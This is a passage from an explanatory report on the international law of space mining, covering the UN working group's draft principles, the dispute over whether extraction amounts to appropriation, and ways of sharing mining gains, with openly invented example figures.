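The opposite criticism is that the blocks create more rules and institutions than mining needs. Sundahl, who supports a register, argues that it could work without a new priority right. Once an operation is publicly registered, the existing duties of due regard and consultation would protect it. He would also move much of the database into the register. If governments could not agree on a treaty, even a voluntary register run by a non-profit organisation might become the normal way to avoid conflicts.

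A voluntary register could start quickly and would suit governments that reject new binding agreements, as the United States does. It would have been less useful to the two companies in the example. Neither had started mining when they applied, so neither had an operation for the other to respect, and the duty to consult does not determine who should have the ice. Sundahl accepts that limits on area and time, and formal priority rights, would probably need new law. His lighter version therefore handles dust and collisions reasonably well, but it is less useful for competition over a scarce deposit, which the blocks address through those limits and rights.

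### How the blocks reached the UN

The group's members promoted their work at COPUOS from the start. The Dutch delegation reported on it to the Legal Subcommittee each year from 2016 to 2018. In March 2020 the two sponsoring governments, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, submitted the finished text as a working paper, *Building blocks for the development of an international framework* (2020). After COPUOS created its own working group on space resources, the Secure World Foundation, one of the Hague group's hosts, recommended that it use the blocks as a starting point, though not necessarily adopt them as a whole.

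In March 2023 Australia, Austria and the Netherlands, all parties to the Moon Agreement, submitted *Relevant considerations for developing a set of initial recommended principles*, which compares the blocks with the Outer Space Treaty, the Moon Agreement and the Artemis Accords theme by theme. Under benefit-sharing, it lists "NIL" for the Outer Space Treaty and the Accords but has entries for the Moon Agreement and the blocks. The three governments did not recommend one text over the others, but the comparison presents the blocks as a possible compromise, since they combine the Accords' acceptance of extraction under national law with some of the Moon Agreement's emphasis on sharing benefits.

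On 12 November 2024, exactly five years after the Hague group adopted the building blocks, Luxembourg and the Netherlands submitted all 20 in the second paper to help shape the UN working group's draft principles. UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* also lists papers from Italy, from Japan and from Luxembourg on its own.

Particular phrases from the blocks are difficult to trace into the UN draft. The draft's clause on safety zones is the obvious candidate, but the Accords have a similar provision, so the drafters could have taken the idea from either. The blocks' influence may be easier to see in national law. The Emirati rules of 2025 include priority rights and a database that closely resemble those in blocks 7 and 18, though on a national scale.

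## The United Nations working group on space resources

COPUOS created the working group in 2021. Its delegates negotiate for their governments, unlike the experts in The Hague. The group is open to all 110 members of the committee, so supporters of joint management, national licensing and the middle position all have to agree on one set of non-binding principles.

### Mandate and timetable

Space resources have had their own item on the Legal Subcommittee's agenda since 2017. For the first few years, delegations exchanged views without negotiating a text. In 2021, most supported creating a working group but disagreed about its aims, according to Opinio Juris' *Space Resource Discussions in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses* (2021). The United States said that the Outer Space Treaty did not provide a comprehensive regime for using space resources, and saw "neither a need nor a practical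 basis to create such a regime" at that stage, but it was willing to join a group with a pragmatic work plan.

The group's mandate, which UNOOSA publishes, is to collect information on space resource activities, study the existing law, assess the benefits of developing it further, write "a set of initial recommended principles" and identify areas for later work. Benefit-sharing appears only among the possible subjects for later work. A state that opposes benefit-sharing can therefore argue for leaving it out of the principles, although the mandate does not rule out including it.

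The group's five-year plan runs from 2023 to 2027. The Space Review reported that by June 2023 the group's only firm decision was to hold an international conference the following year. The plan scheduled the first draft for 2026, but in 2024 the group asked its chair and vice-chair to prepare one. The chair, the Polish ambassador Andrzej Misztal, died early in 2025. The vice-chair, the Australian law professor Steven Freeland, circulated the draft that March and later became chair, with Ayman Ahmed of Egypt as vice-chair.

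Under the plan, COPUOS must agree to the final text by consensus in 2027. The General Assembly may then adopt it as a resolution or take some other action.

### The ten principles in the first draft

The United Nations' *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025) has two parts. Part 1 contains ten principles on subjects where Freeland saw a common understanding "in general terms". Part 2 contains provisions that some delegations wanted but that lacked such an understanding. The agreement in Part 1 was more about concepts than wording, and many of its phrases are in square brackets, which UN drafters use to mark words that not everyone has accepted.

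Principle 1 requires resource activities to comply with international law, in particular the Outer Space Treaty. It refers to "other applicable" UN treaties without naming the Moon Agreement.

Principle 2 leaves all states free to conduct resource activities in space but bars national appropriation. The draft defines these activities to include extraction, though its definition of the resources is still in brackets and is covered in a later section. Together, the two rules seem to imply that at least some extraction is lawful. Bracketed words would extend the ban to "indirect" appropriation, which could matter if a company's mine kept everyone else out of a crater without any government claiming the ground.

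Under Principle 3, states would use space resources only for peaceful purposes. The Outer Space Treaty applies that rule to the Moon and other celestial bodies but not to the open space between them. The principle could therefore raise new questions, such as whether a plant in orbit may turn lunar ice into fuel for military satellites.

Principle 4 gives priority to human life and health, and requires states to help anyone in danger.

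The environmental duties in Principle 5 are more demanding. States would have to keep their activities sustainable, avoid harmful contamination and limit debris. Afterwards, they would have to restore the affected areas to their original condition "to the greatest extent practicable". The ice-mining company could fill in its pits and remove its machines, but it could not put back the ice, so the duty would depend heavily on the meaning of "practicable".

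Under Principle 6, states would give priority to scientific missions that promote the interests of all humankind, and to resource activities that support those missions. The company would benefit if it supplied water to a research base, but probably not if it sold fuel to commercial satellites. The principle does not specify what priority means in practice, for example whether a mine would have to move to make room for a telescope.

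Under Principle 7, the state would report the nature, location and results of an operation to the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists while the operation is under way. It would also share relevant technical data, which the Outer Space Treaty does not clearly require. A bracketed phrase would limit both duties to what is "feasible and practicable", and a company could use it to justify keeping its best survey maps private. The UN may also struggle to handle the information. In April 2026 the Maldives pointed out that a planned repository for reports on space activities still had no budget, according to the UN transcript.

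Principle 8 requires due regard for other states, including those that cannot mine now "but may wish to do so in the future". This arguably goes further than the 1967 treaty, because miners would have to consider the interests even of countries with no operations to disturb. A state that feared interference could ask for consultations, and the other state would have to hold them in good faith.

Principle 9 would require a government to have a procedure for reviewing a company's plans before allowing the company to mine, and to supervise the work afterwards. Bracketed text would add an environmental impact assessment.

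Principle 10 lets states review and revise the principles through COPUOS but sets no date for doing so. Because the committee works by consensus, any state satisfied with the first version could block changes.

These ten principles would do little to help the two companies in the previous section that wanted the same ice. The companies would have to exchange information, and their governments would have to consult if asked. Part 1 contains no priority right, register or procedure for settling disputes.

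### The provisions that Freeland set apart

The most contested sentence in Part 2 repeats, almost word for word, the claim in the Artemis Accords that extraction is not inherently appropriation. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) shows that the sentence was still in Part 2 in October 2025. It would bind nobody, but it is sharply disputed, probably because if all members of COPUOS accepted it, mining states could later cite it as evidence that the parties to the Outer Space Treaty agree on what Article II means.

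Part 2 would also let a state set up a temporary safety zone around an operation where necessary to ensure safety and avoid harmful interference. In April 2026 Russia objected to attempts to use such zones to create special regimes for parts of celestial bodies. Chile worried that other states might treat a zone as a form of exclusion, and suggested limits that would keep zones temporary and non-exclusive. Italy wanted more detail on how the zones would work alongside free access. Chile and Italy asked for conditions rather than a ban, so a compromise seems more likely on safety zones than on extraction.

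Another provision would require states to "avoid depletion" of resources in an area, or the destruction of a celestial body. Every ice mine depletes its deposit to some extent, and the text sets no threshold. The two companies in the earlier example would take about a twelfth of their deposit, which might be acceptable. Processing an entire small asteroid would clearly break the rule. A separate proposal would protect places of scientific, historical or cultural interest, and Germany has particularly supported protecting scientific sites.

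Part 1 requires states to report on their activities while carrying them out, whereas Part 2 would require notice beforehand, including measures to prevent interference. Part 2 would also require a state to consult others before starting work that it had reason to believe might interfere with theirs. It is odd that this second proposal is disputed, because Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty already imposes nearly the same duty. Parties to the treaty would still have that duty if the proposal were left out, but the principles would be weaker than existing law on one of the few points where that law is fairly specific.

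Part 2 lists benefit-sharing among fifteen subjects that a future revision might cover. The list also includes technology transfer, ownership rights, giving other states a portion of the extracted material, and an international mechanism that could license mining, register equipment or help resolve disputes. None of this would create a duty to share anything. In March 2025 delegations had no common understanding even on naming these subjects for later discussion, although the mandate they approved in 2021 had mentioned benefit-sharing as possible further work.

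### From the first draft to the September 2026 text

Progress on the wording was slow at first. UNOOSA's schedule for the May 2025 session lists five formal and four informal meetings. The resulting text, Freeland and Ahmed's *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, was published that July. It has changes to the preamble, headings and definitions, but the operative clauses of the first nine principles are the same as in March.

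The July text also includes three proposals, from unnamed members, that the group had not yet discussed in detail. One, on international cooperation, calls for training, technology transfer and joint missions, and for states to explore UN mechanisms for sharing benefits equitably. Another, headed "Control", would have states consider creating "a special international body" to ensure that mining complies with international law.

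The third proposal, by contrast, would replace the preamble and the review clause with a text that describes the principles as "enabling" and not legally binding. States would apply them voluntarily, through their own procedures and as far as feasible. The proposal stresses predictability for investors and cites both the Hague building blocks and the Accords. Its supporters and those of an international body could accept many of the same headings but would be agreeing to very different documents.

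Further drafts followed in October and December 2025. In April 2026 the group held eight meetings during the Legal Subcommittee's session and three more just before or after it. It worked through the preamble, the definitions and then the principles in order. Austria welcomed the progress but complained of "many brackets, many options" and urged the chairs to be bold in updating the text.

Freeland published a consolidated draft in September 2026 to go with the group's online meeting on the 24th. In *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, Ünüvar (2026) reports that earlier alternatives "have been selected, combined or removed" and treats the draft as a guide to where agreement is emerging. Ünüvar, a law lecturer, advises the Moon Village Association, which is an observer at COPUOS.

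When the draft had several options in brackets, each delegation could defend its own wording. Now that the chair has consolidated them, a delegation that dislikes his choice has to ask for a change. Members have not yet agreed to the clauses that Freeland kept, and a clause he removed can come back if a member insists on it. The final wording may differ considerably from the 2025 texts, which remain useful mainly as a record of what divided the members.

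### What governments want from the principles

The positions below come from statements to the Legal Subcommittee in April 2026, except Brazil's preference for binding rules, which the country stated in May 2025, according to a United Nations transcript.

| Delegation | Form of the rules | Sharing of benefits |
|---|---|---|
| United States | High-level, non-binding principles | Discussion is counterproductive before large-scale extraction |
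| United Kingdom | Non-binding principles with a review mechanism | Technology transfer only if voluntary and mutually agreed |
| Netherlands | Gradual rules, with more work on priority rights, registration and disputes | Easier access to scientific results and shared information |
| China | Guidance, perhaps with a registration system for operations | Refine the principle of benefit-sharing |
| Russia | Recommendations, agreed definitions and mechanisms to monitor mining | No specific proposal |
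| Brazil | Universally recognised rules, preferably binding | Discuss all the mechanisms proposed |
| Iran | Eventually a comprehensive, binding framework | Share knowledge and technology |

No government in the table asked for a mining authority with the power to refuse permission. The closest was Russia, which wanted mechanisms to monitor mining and to establish liability and oversight duties. Colombia, which is not in the table, wanted international rules that would penalise bad practices by states and companies. Greece went further in its choice of models, suggesting that the group could draw on the International Seabed Authority, the ITU's management of radio frequencies and the Antarctic regime, according to the UN record of its general statement. Türkiye argued against importing rules from other fields, such as maritime law, into documents on outer space.

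The Group of 77 and China, a coalition of developing countries for which India spoke, expressed concern about national laws that allow the exploitation of celestial bodies. It raised the possibility of an international instrument to guide commercial activities, but did not say whether it should be binding. South Africa argued that the working group should not "validate unilateral national approaches". Brazil's new space law allows for space resource activities, but the country does not intend to write detailed domestic rules before there is a broad international understanding.

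Canada defended national laws as a way to meet the Outer Space Treaty's duty to authorise and supervise companies. It suggested that guidance on such laws could be the group's next task. Saudi Arabia, the only state to have left the Moon Agreement, told the subcommittee that it had drafted its own regulations on space resources for public consultation.

Britain, which paid more attention to verbs than most delegations, wanted the principles to use "should" instead of "shall", and would have preferred "will" to either. With Australia and Canada, it also proposed stating in the preamble that the principles create no legally binding rights or obligations. Although the text is known to be non-binding, cautious governments have reason to guard against its gaining legal force later.

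Germany asked for an outcome "going beyond a restatement of existing law", and the Netherlands asked for enough legal certainty for operators, which would require more work on priority rights. France favoured starting with scientific research and support for exploration missions, where agreement is easier. China submitted draft wording on how to reconcile the freedom to use resources with non-appropriation. These governments disagree on much of the content, but all of them would accept something between voluntary guidance and an international authority.

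The United States now supports a set of principles, although in 2021 it doubted that any new regime was needed. But it regards the Accords as the starting point and plans to base its contributions partly on early demonstration missions. Results from one of these, the VIPER rover, will probably come too late for the first version of the text.

### The chances of consensus by 2027

The group has little negotiating time left. According to the United Nations transcript, Freeland told the subcommittee in April 2026 that the group would hold up to six meetings before the next session. The group's online meetings in April and September 2025 were scheduled for an hour and a half each, and six meetings of that length would total nine hours. A single three-minute statement from each of the 110 members would take five and a half of those hours.

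The committee's growth makes this harder. It gained six members in 2026, and four more countries have applied, according to *COPUOS at a turning point* (Martinez, 2026), published by the Secure World Foundation. Martinez argues that a larger committee has more legitimacy but takes longer to agree. Not every member takes part, however. 84 countries attended the June 2026 session, and many delegations will presumably follow a larger group such as the Group of 77.

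The UN is also short of cash, because some governments pay their contributions late or not at all. Jardine (2025) reported in *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* that by May 2025 the UN's space office had cut back to core events such as COPUOS meetings. The UN shortened the June 2026 session from eight days to seven and limited most statements to three or four minutes. Martinez adds that much of the substantive work moved into informal consultations held only in English. The Group of 77 wants the working group to negotiate in formal sessions, with interpretation into all official languages. A translated draft helps, but a delegation that could not follow the informal talks may reopen points that others thought were settled.

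A dispute over the term "developing countries" has made matters worse. In February 2026 the United States rejected the term in the Scientific and Technical Subcommittee and proposed "countries in special situations" instead. That session ended with only a procedural report, according to the Global Network Against Weapons and Nuclear Power in Space's *Is COPUOS at a turning point?*. Delegations tried several alternatives in June, but China and others insisted on explicit references to developing countries.

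The principles could avoid this quarrel. Part 1 of the 2025 draft doesn't use the disputed term. Like the Outer Space Treaty, it refers to all states "irrespective of their degree of economic or scientific development". It also refers to states that cannot yet mine. But the term does appear in the proposed principle on international cooperation, so a compromise on benefit-sharing could revive the quarrel.

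Other phrases could cause similar trouble. The United States also objects to "sustainable" and prefers "responsible and long-term development", but the group's mandate requires principles for "sustainable" activities, and the word appears in the heading of Principle 5. The 2025 preamble also draws on the Pact for the Future, a 2024 General Assembly declaration. Argentina told COPUOS in June 2026 that it had disassociated itself from the Pact, according to the United Nations transcript. Drafters could delete that reference with little objection, whereas replacing "sustainable" would upset many more governments.

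Disputes of this kind kept COPUOS from agreeing on its report at its June 2026 session, which left it without an agreed agenda or schedule for itself and its subcommittees in 2027. It asked Italy, its chair, to hold consultations so that both could be settled at the General Assembly in October. The Assembly can decide by majority vote, so a single objection there need not block a schedule. Without one, the working group has no assured formal session before its deadline and would have to rely on its online meetings.

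There are also reasons for optimism. No government that spoke in April opposed having principles, and the United States, China and Russia all supported some version of them. In 2019, after about nine years of work, COPUOS adopted 21 voluntary guidelines on keeping space activities sustainable and left out others on which members could not agree. Freeland divided the first draft into two parts, which makes the same approach possible here.

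The easiest text to agree on would stay close to Part 1, with a review clause and perhaps narrow provisions on prior notice and safety zones. It would omit the sentence on extraction and any mechanism for sharing benefits. Omitting both looks more achievable than including both as a trade, because Russia opposes national laws that legalise the appropriation of extracted minerals and the United States does not want to discuss benefit-sharing yet.

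Benefit-sharing has another possible route through the committee. The African Group and several other countries, including Brazil, Mexico and Pakistan, have started an initiative called Space for Development, which Germany now supports. In June, Egypt described it as a flexible framework for international cooperation and for sharing the benefits of space activities in general. If this initiative were making progress, supporters of benefit-sharing might accept weaker wording in the principles. They might equally see the principles as giving them more leverage, because the countries that want to mine need something from them.

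A modest set of principles therefore seems possible in 2027, though a delay of a year or more would not be surprising. The committee would have to adopt the principles and the working group's final report by consensus, a year after it failed to adopt its annual report. Extending the group's mandate would also require consensus.

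## Does extracting a resource amount to appropriating territory?

The UN principles will probably leave out the disputed sentence on extraction, so states will still have to interpret Article II of the Outer Space Treaty to decide whether mining is a form of appropriation. If it is, no government can lawfully license the ice-mining company. Otherwise, the remaining questions are who shares the gains and how operators avoid interfering with each other.

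Lawyers have reached opposite conclusions. The board of the International Institute of Space Law (IISL) found in 2015 that the new American mining law did not violate the treaty, as *International Institute of Space Law OK With U.S. Asteroid Mining Law* reported. *A Historical Perspective on Space Resource Exploitation* (Badreddine, 2025) concludes that the treaty, as its drafters understood it, prohibited mining. Luxembourg's Council of State considered the question still open in 2017 and warned that the country's bill could not give investors the legal certainty it promised. On balance, the case for owning extracted material is stronger, but it does not extend to the long exclusive rights that miners most want.

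### The argument that extraction is lawful

The argument starts from Article I, which makes space "free for exploration and use by all States". Nobody disputes this.

The argument that mining is lawful assumes that "use" includes using something up. In *Mining for Meaning*, Leon (2018) consulted dictionaries from the 1960s and found the word broad enough to cover a crew turning lunar material into fuel or food. None of the definitions clearly covered large-scale harvesting for sale, for which the drafters could have written "exploitation". But ice that a company sells is no more used up than ice that a crew drinks, so the distinction between them must rest on something other than the word "use". A bigger difficulty is that Article II bars appropriation "by means of use", so a broad reading of "use" cannot by itself make mining lawful.

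The next premise is that Article II concerns only claims to territory. "Sovereignty" and "occupation" come from the law on how states acquire land, and Su thinks the ban is meant to prevent conflicts over competing territorial claims. On this reading, a state breaches Article II by treating a crater as its own, but not by removing material from it.

Finally, removed material is no longer territory. Cyrus Vance, the US Secretary of State, told senators in 1979 that the ban covers natural resources only while they are "in place". Mining law on Earth often works similarly. Coal, for example, becomes movable property once a miner cuts it from the seam.

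Jakhu and Freeland find support for the view that extraction is not appropriation in the Moon Agreement, which repeats the ban on appropriation but also plans for exploitation, so its drafters evidently thought the two were compatible. Byers and Boley, in *Space Mining*, reply that the agreement postponed the question of exploitation, which shows that states had not agreed on it. The inference about the drafters seems sound, but the Moon Agreement has only 17 parties and cannot settle the meaning of the Outer Space Treaty, which has 116.

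### Fish from the high seas

Supporters of space mining often compare space with the high seas. The 1958 Convention on the High Seas bars states from claiming sovereignty over any part of them, yet a crew that catches a tuna there owns it and can sell it.

Leon objects that the law of the sea expressly lists a freedom to fish, while the Outer Space Treaty lists no freedom to mine. Drawing on the debates over seabed minerals, Badreddine adds that a mineral deposit stays in place and does not replenish itself on any human timescale, and that a company will want exclusive rights over a large area before it invests. Tommy Koh, who presided over the Law of the Sea Conference, rejected the comparison between fish and seabed minerals on similar grounds.

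Seabed mining is a closer precedent than fishing, and lawyers had discussed it before 1967. In 1955 the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the 1958 convention, considered a commentary that listed a freedom to exploit the subsoil of the high seas. One member objected that no such right existed, but the commission adopted the passage by 9 votes to 1, with one abstention. In its final commentary a year later, the commission said it had not specifically mentioned this freedom because such mining was not yet important enough to need special rules. Badreddine infers that seabed mining was not an established freedom. That may be right, but most of the commission evidently saw no conflict between mining an area and a ban on sovereignty over it.

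The comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that someone can own the catch without owning the sea. It doesn't show that Article II allows the same in space, because Article II uses the word "appropriation". The comparison also counts against exclusive rights in a deposit because, as Su points out, the freedom to fish would mean nothing if anyone could claim fish that were still in the water.

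### Lunar and asteroid samples since 1969

States have owned pieces of the Moon for more than half a century, and no state has seriously objected. Apollo astronauts brought back 382 kilograms of rock and soil between 1969 and 1972, and Soviet probes returned about 300 grams. Japan and China have since collected samples of their own.

Governments have also treated lunar material as property. The United States gave Honduras a lunar sample, which somebody stole and sold to an American buyer. In 2003 a federal court ordered the buyer to forfeit the sample, partly because the court recognised Honduras as the owner, as Leon recounts. In 2012 Congress let former astronauts keep equipment they had saved as souvenirs, but not lunar rocks.

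Private sales are weaker evidence. Sotheby's sold three fragments from the Soviet Luna 16 mission for $442,500 in 1993 and again for $855,000 in 2018. Byers and Boley note that nothing indicates that Moscow approved either sale. But the fragments had been a gift to the widow of Sergei Korolev, the former head of the Soviet space programme, which suggests that they were already treated as property.

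Critics answer that these were small scientific samples, and that Article I protects scientific investigation. That protection explains why states may collect samples, but not why they may own them or give them away. The samples are therefore good evidence against the view that Article II forbids all ownership of material from space, but they are weak evidence about mining. A government that tolerated the collection of 382 kilograms for laboratories has not thereby accepted the extraction of a thousand tonnes a year for sale.

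### The argument that extraction is appropriation

Opponents of mining start by arguing that "appropriation" is broader than "sovereignty". Early American and Soviet drafts of the UN resolutions that preceded the treaty referred to sovereignty, but the resolutions themselves used "national appropriation". Badreddine argues that if the two words meant the same, Article II would be redundant, since it would ban sovereignty "by claim of sovereignty". But the article could simply mean that no state may annex any part of space, whether by proclaiming sovereignty or by occupying it.

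Leon gives a better example from American water law, under which a person appropriates water by diverting it and putting it to beneficial use. Appropriation can therefore concern the resource alone. Melting the ice in a crater and selling the water would closely fit that definition.

On this argument, the words "by any other means" in Article II also cover private title granted by a state. Stephen Gorove, an early space lawyer, argued in 1969 that Article II did not bind private individuals acting on their own account. That is hard to reconcile with Article VI, which makes states responsible for what their nationals do in space. The space lawyer Fabio Tronchetti adds that property rights need a state to confer and enforce them, an argument Leon adopts. On this view, a state that does not own the Moon's ice cannot give a company title to it.

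But governments recognise a fishing crew's title to its catch without having owned the fish. IISL's *Space Resources* describes the national mining laws similarly, as statements of each country's position on extracted resources that involve no claim of sovereignty. Tronchetti's point would be stronger against a law that reserved a deposit for one company before anyone had dug it up.

Opponents also hold that resources are part of the celestial body they come from. On Earth, a state that mines in another's territory without consent violates its sovereignty, which suggests that minerals are part of the territory. Luxembourg's Council of State relied on this link between minerals and territory to reject a comparison with the US General Mining Act of 1872, under which a person can own minerals without owning the land. The council reasoned that this arrangement works because the mines lie on territory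 under a state's sovereignty, which no state has over the Moon.

In the 1960s, the lawyers Wilfred Jenks and Eugene Brooks disagreed about the scope of the ban on appropriating celestial bodies. Jenks thought it did not cover their minerals. Brooks replied that it protects portions of a body as well as the whole. Brooks must be right about areas of the surface, or a state could annex the Moon piece by piece. But if every detached rock also counted as a protected portion, governments could not own the Apollo samples.

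The argument from exclusion is harder to answer, because a company that can keep rivals away from a deposit until it runs out controls that place, however the arrangement is described in its licence. Gorove defined appropriation as taking property for one's own or exclusive use with a sense of permanence, and a long-lived mine could come close to meeting that definition.

Badreddine supports this with colonial history. In 1966 Chile told the General Assembly's First Committee that Article II eliminated colonialism in space, and Brazil said that it guarded against rivalries like those of the age of discovery, though neither mentioned minerals. The East India Company controlled parts of India long before Britain imposed direct rule in 1858, so it would be odd if a rule against colonialism applied only to governments.

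### Four hard cases

Scientific samples are the hardest case for the argument that extracting a resource appropriates territory. In April 1972, the Apollo 16 astronaut Charlie Duke collected lunar soil and rock with a 5.5-inch scoop, as Reynolds, Verdon and colleagues recall in *Resource Extraction in Outer Space*. If every piece of the Moon is territory, this was appropriation. Opponents of mining can make an exception for science, but Article II of the Outer Space Treaty contains none, and Article I provides for freedom of scientific investigation without mentioning ownership.

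Suppose a company removes all the ice from a crater over thirty years and then leaves. It never claimed the ground, and anyone may now enter. Formally, the argument that extraction is not appropriation still holds, but the ice was probably the only reason anyone wanted to go there, so free access is now of little use. Opponents of that argument also face a difficulty, because they need to explain how much ice a company can take before lawful sampling becomes unlawful mining. A rule against depleting an area, like the one proposed in the UN draft, would address the problem more directly than Article II of the Outer Space Treaty does.

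If a company receives a 15-year exclusive right to an ice deposit and its government renews that right four times, rivals must stay away for 75 years. The argument for extraction is little help here, because it depends on the material having left the ground, and this right covers ice that is still there. Radi considers a safety zone compatible with Article II as long as it is reasonably temporary. That seems sensible, but there is no agreed limit on how long "temporary" can be.

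In 1967 the Soviet lawyer G. P. Zhukov proposed that an installation on the Moon should give its state an exclusive right to exploit the resources around it, similar to a coastal state's right over its continental shelf. Brooks objected that the Moon does not adjoin any state's coast, and that the treaty on the continental shelf expressly grants sovereign rights, while the Outer Space Treaty bars appropriation. The proposal never won general acceptance.

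However, excluding others cannot by itself amount to appropriation, because a research station also keeps others off the ground it stands on, and the Outer Space Treaty allows stations. The size, duration and purpose of the zone must therefore matter. The source of the right may matter too, because Article II bans *national* appropriation. An exclusive right that states grant jointly through an international register would be easier to defend than one granted by a single government.

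In 2023 NASA gave the company TransAstra a contract to build an inflatable device that could envelop an object in space. An asteroid 10 metres across, with a density of 2 tonnes per cubic metre, has a mass of roughly 1,000 tonnes. If a company bagged and processed an entire asteroid of this size, no celestial body would be left for anyone else to visit. The whole case for extraction depends on distinguishing the body from the material removed from it, and that distinction would disappear.

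One way to avoid the question is to define "celestial body" narrowly. The Space Review cites a legal definition that covers only natural objects that people cannot artificially move from their orbits. An asteroid that could be captured in a bag and moved would then not count as a celestial body. But this definition would protect fewer bodies as engines improved, which is a strange result for a rule meant to restrain the most capable states. The more usual definition includes every natural object beyond the atmosphere, down to meteoroids. It creates the opposite difficulty for opponents of mining, because a probe that caught a single grain of dust would have appropriated a celestial body.

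The Artemis Accords' claim that extraction is not "inherently" appropriation therefore looks correct as worded. It holds for a scoop of material and probably for a modest mine, but it does not establish that a government may reserve a deposit for decades or let a company consume an entire asteroid.

### What the evidence shows

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets out how to interpret a treaty. It is more recent than the Outer Space Treaty, but lawyers widely accept that it reflects customary rules. Interpreters start with the ordinary meaning of the words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They then consider later agreements and agreed practice, and turn to the negotiating record last.

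Byers and Boley go through these steps in order and find nothing that answers the question. The preamble's goals of peace and benefit for all peoples, for example, are compatible with a system with or without property rights. They conclude that the treaty does not address ownership of extracted resources and that the American position is "at least tenable".

The negotiators knew about the gap. In July 1966 the French delegate asked whether "use" meant only activities such as launching satellites or also exploitation, and mentioned mineral extraction. The Soviet delegate replied that no activity on the Moon could justify national appropriation, and that a treaty could deal only with the problems of its time. The following month, Belgium noted that several delegations had read "non-appropriation" as covering private property titles, "apparently without contradiction". Australia complained that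 the draft did not make this clear. By December France was satisfied that the treaty prohibited claims to property rights in space.

These statements are the best historical evidence against the legality of mining, but none of the speakers specified whether they meant only land or also extracted resources such as ice. Badreddine, who relies on the statements, concedes that the treaty did not clearly ban the appropriation of minerals.

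The American record is no clearer. At a Senate hearing in 1967, Senator Lausche suggested that any party could use whatever it found on a celestial body. Arthur Goldberg, the US ambassador to the United Nations, answered "No, no" and said the treaty meant that states were free to explore. Prompted by the chairman, he then agreed that they were also free to use space. When the chairman added that this freedom was not exclusive, Goldberg replied only that "everyone is free".

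Later practice is mixed. Su sees a clear trend towards treating exploitation as part of the freedom to use space, and the national mining laws and the Accords support this. But in 2020 the head of Russia's space agency said that it would not accept attempts to "privatize the Moon", and in 2021 Indonesia told COPUOS that non-appropriation and common heritage both apply to space resources. The Accords have 78 signatories, so about a third or more of the parties to the Outer Space Treaty have not signed them.

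Ünüvar, in *Does International Space Law Permit the Prioritisation of Scientific Resource Activities*, describes extraction as a grey zone. A state also risks being accused of reading the treaty selectively if it finds permission to mine in the broad wording but refuses to find any priority for science there, or if it does the reverse.

### What would settle the question

The International Court of Justice could rule on the question if two states agreed to bring it a dispute, but the judgment would bind only them. The General Assembly could instead vote by majority to ask the court for an advisory opinion. The opinion would not be binding, though governments and investors would find it hard to ignore.

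The parties to the Outer Space Treaty could also agree on what Article II means, in a text that need not be legally binding.

Otherwise, state practice may settle the question. If a company openly sold lunar ice under a national licence, and the other parties knew but did not object for years, their silence could become evidence that they accepted it. Silence is evidence only where a state could be expected to react, and a single clear protest from a party would make general agreement hard to prove. Practice would also settle the legality only of the kinds of activity states had carried out, so selling a few tonnes of ice to NASA would not establish a right to exclude others from the crater for fifty years.

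## Whether gains must be shared, and what happened on the deep seabed

Even if the ice-mining company can legally sell what it digs up, it might owe other countries part of the proceeds. The Outer Space Treaty requires space activities to benefit all countries, and some governments read this as a duty to share the gains from mining. Others think a mining state can meet the requirement by publishing data, giving foreign scientists access and making space services cheaper for everyone.

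The argument for a duty to share is that Article I of the Outer Space Treaty uses "shall" and is in the body of the treaty, not the preamble, so it ought to require something that states would not have done anyway. The argument against is that nobody can comply with a duty to pay that has no amount, recipient or deadline. The US Senate Foreign Relations Committee took this side in 1967, recording its understanding that Article I left the United States free to decide how to share the benefits of its space activities. In 1996 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on space cooperation that leaves states free to determine all aspects of their participation.

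Practice also supports the narrower reading. Operators of communications satellites have kept their profits for decades, and other governments have not generally treated this as a breach of Article I, so the treaty probably does not require payment now. But satellites are an imperfect precedent for mining, because a latecomer can take a retired satellite's place in orbit but cannot mine ice that someone has already sold. The argument about cheaper services is also weaker than it sounds. A lunar mine that lowered the cost of fuel would mainly save money for the few agencies working on the Moon, and a country that uses space only for weather forecasts might not benefit noticeably.

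### Four ways to share the gains from one mine

Suppose the Luxembourg company from the earlier example sells its 1,000 tonnes of water a year to lunar bases for $500,000 a tonne. (These figures are invented too.) Its revenue is $500 million and its costs are $400 million, so its profit is $100 million. In a bad year the price falls by a fifth, and the company only breaks even.

A compulsory royalty takes a fixed percentage of sales. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea offered seabed miners a rate of 5 per cent of the value of their metals for the first ten years and 12 per cent after that. On those terms, the lunar company would owe $25 million a year at first and $60 million a year from the eleventh year.

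A voluntary fund, like the one in the Hague building blocks, would receive whatever the company chose to give. Technology transfer could mean training foreign engineers or licensing the design of an excavator to a competitor. Under a reserved share, the company would set aside some of the water for other countries.

| Model | What others receive in a normal year | What they receive in a bad year |
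|---|---|---|
| Royalty of 5 per cent | $25 million | $20 million |
| Voluntary fund | Perhaps $1 million | Probably nothing |
| Technology transfer | Training that costs $3 million, and a licence for the excavator design | The same, if the duty is binding |
| Reserved share of 5 per cent | 50 tonnes of water, worth $25 million | 50 tonnes of water, worth $20 million |

The royalty is the only one of the four that would reliably produce money for a country without a space programme, though not much. Split equally among the 116 parties to the Outer Space Treaty, $25 million comes to about $215,000 each. If only the forty poorest parties shared it, each would still get just $625,000. If NASA were the main customer, the company would probably try to add the royalty to its price, in which case American taxpayers would pay part of it.

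Royalties are also hard on a struggling mine, because the company would owe $20 million even in a year when it made no profit. A charge on profits would avoid this but would be easier to evade. If the company bought its launches from its own parent, for example, the parent could raise the price by $50 million and halve the taxable profit.

Technology transfer could be worth more than cash to a country that already has engineers and a space industry, such as Brazil, but it would do little for the poorest countries. Export-control laws also restrict such transfers, because rockets and missiles use much of the same technology.

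The reserved water is worth $25 million only if its owner can use or sell it. If the bases need just 1,000 tonnes a year, every reserved tonne they buy replaces a tonne they would have bought from the company, so the scheme costs the company as much as a 5 per cent royalty. If nobody buys the reserved water, the recipients own 50 tonnes of water on the Moon that they cannot collect.

### The seabed regime of 1982

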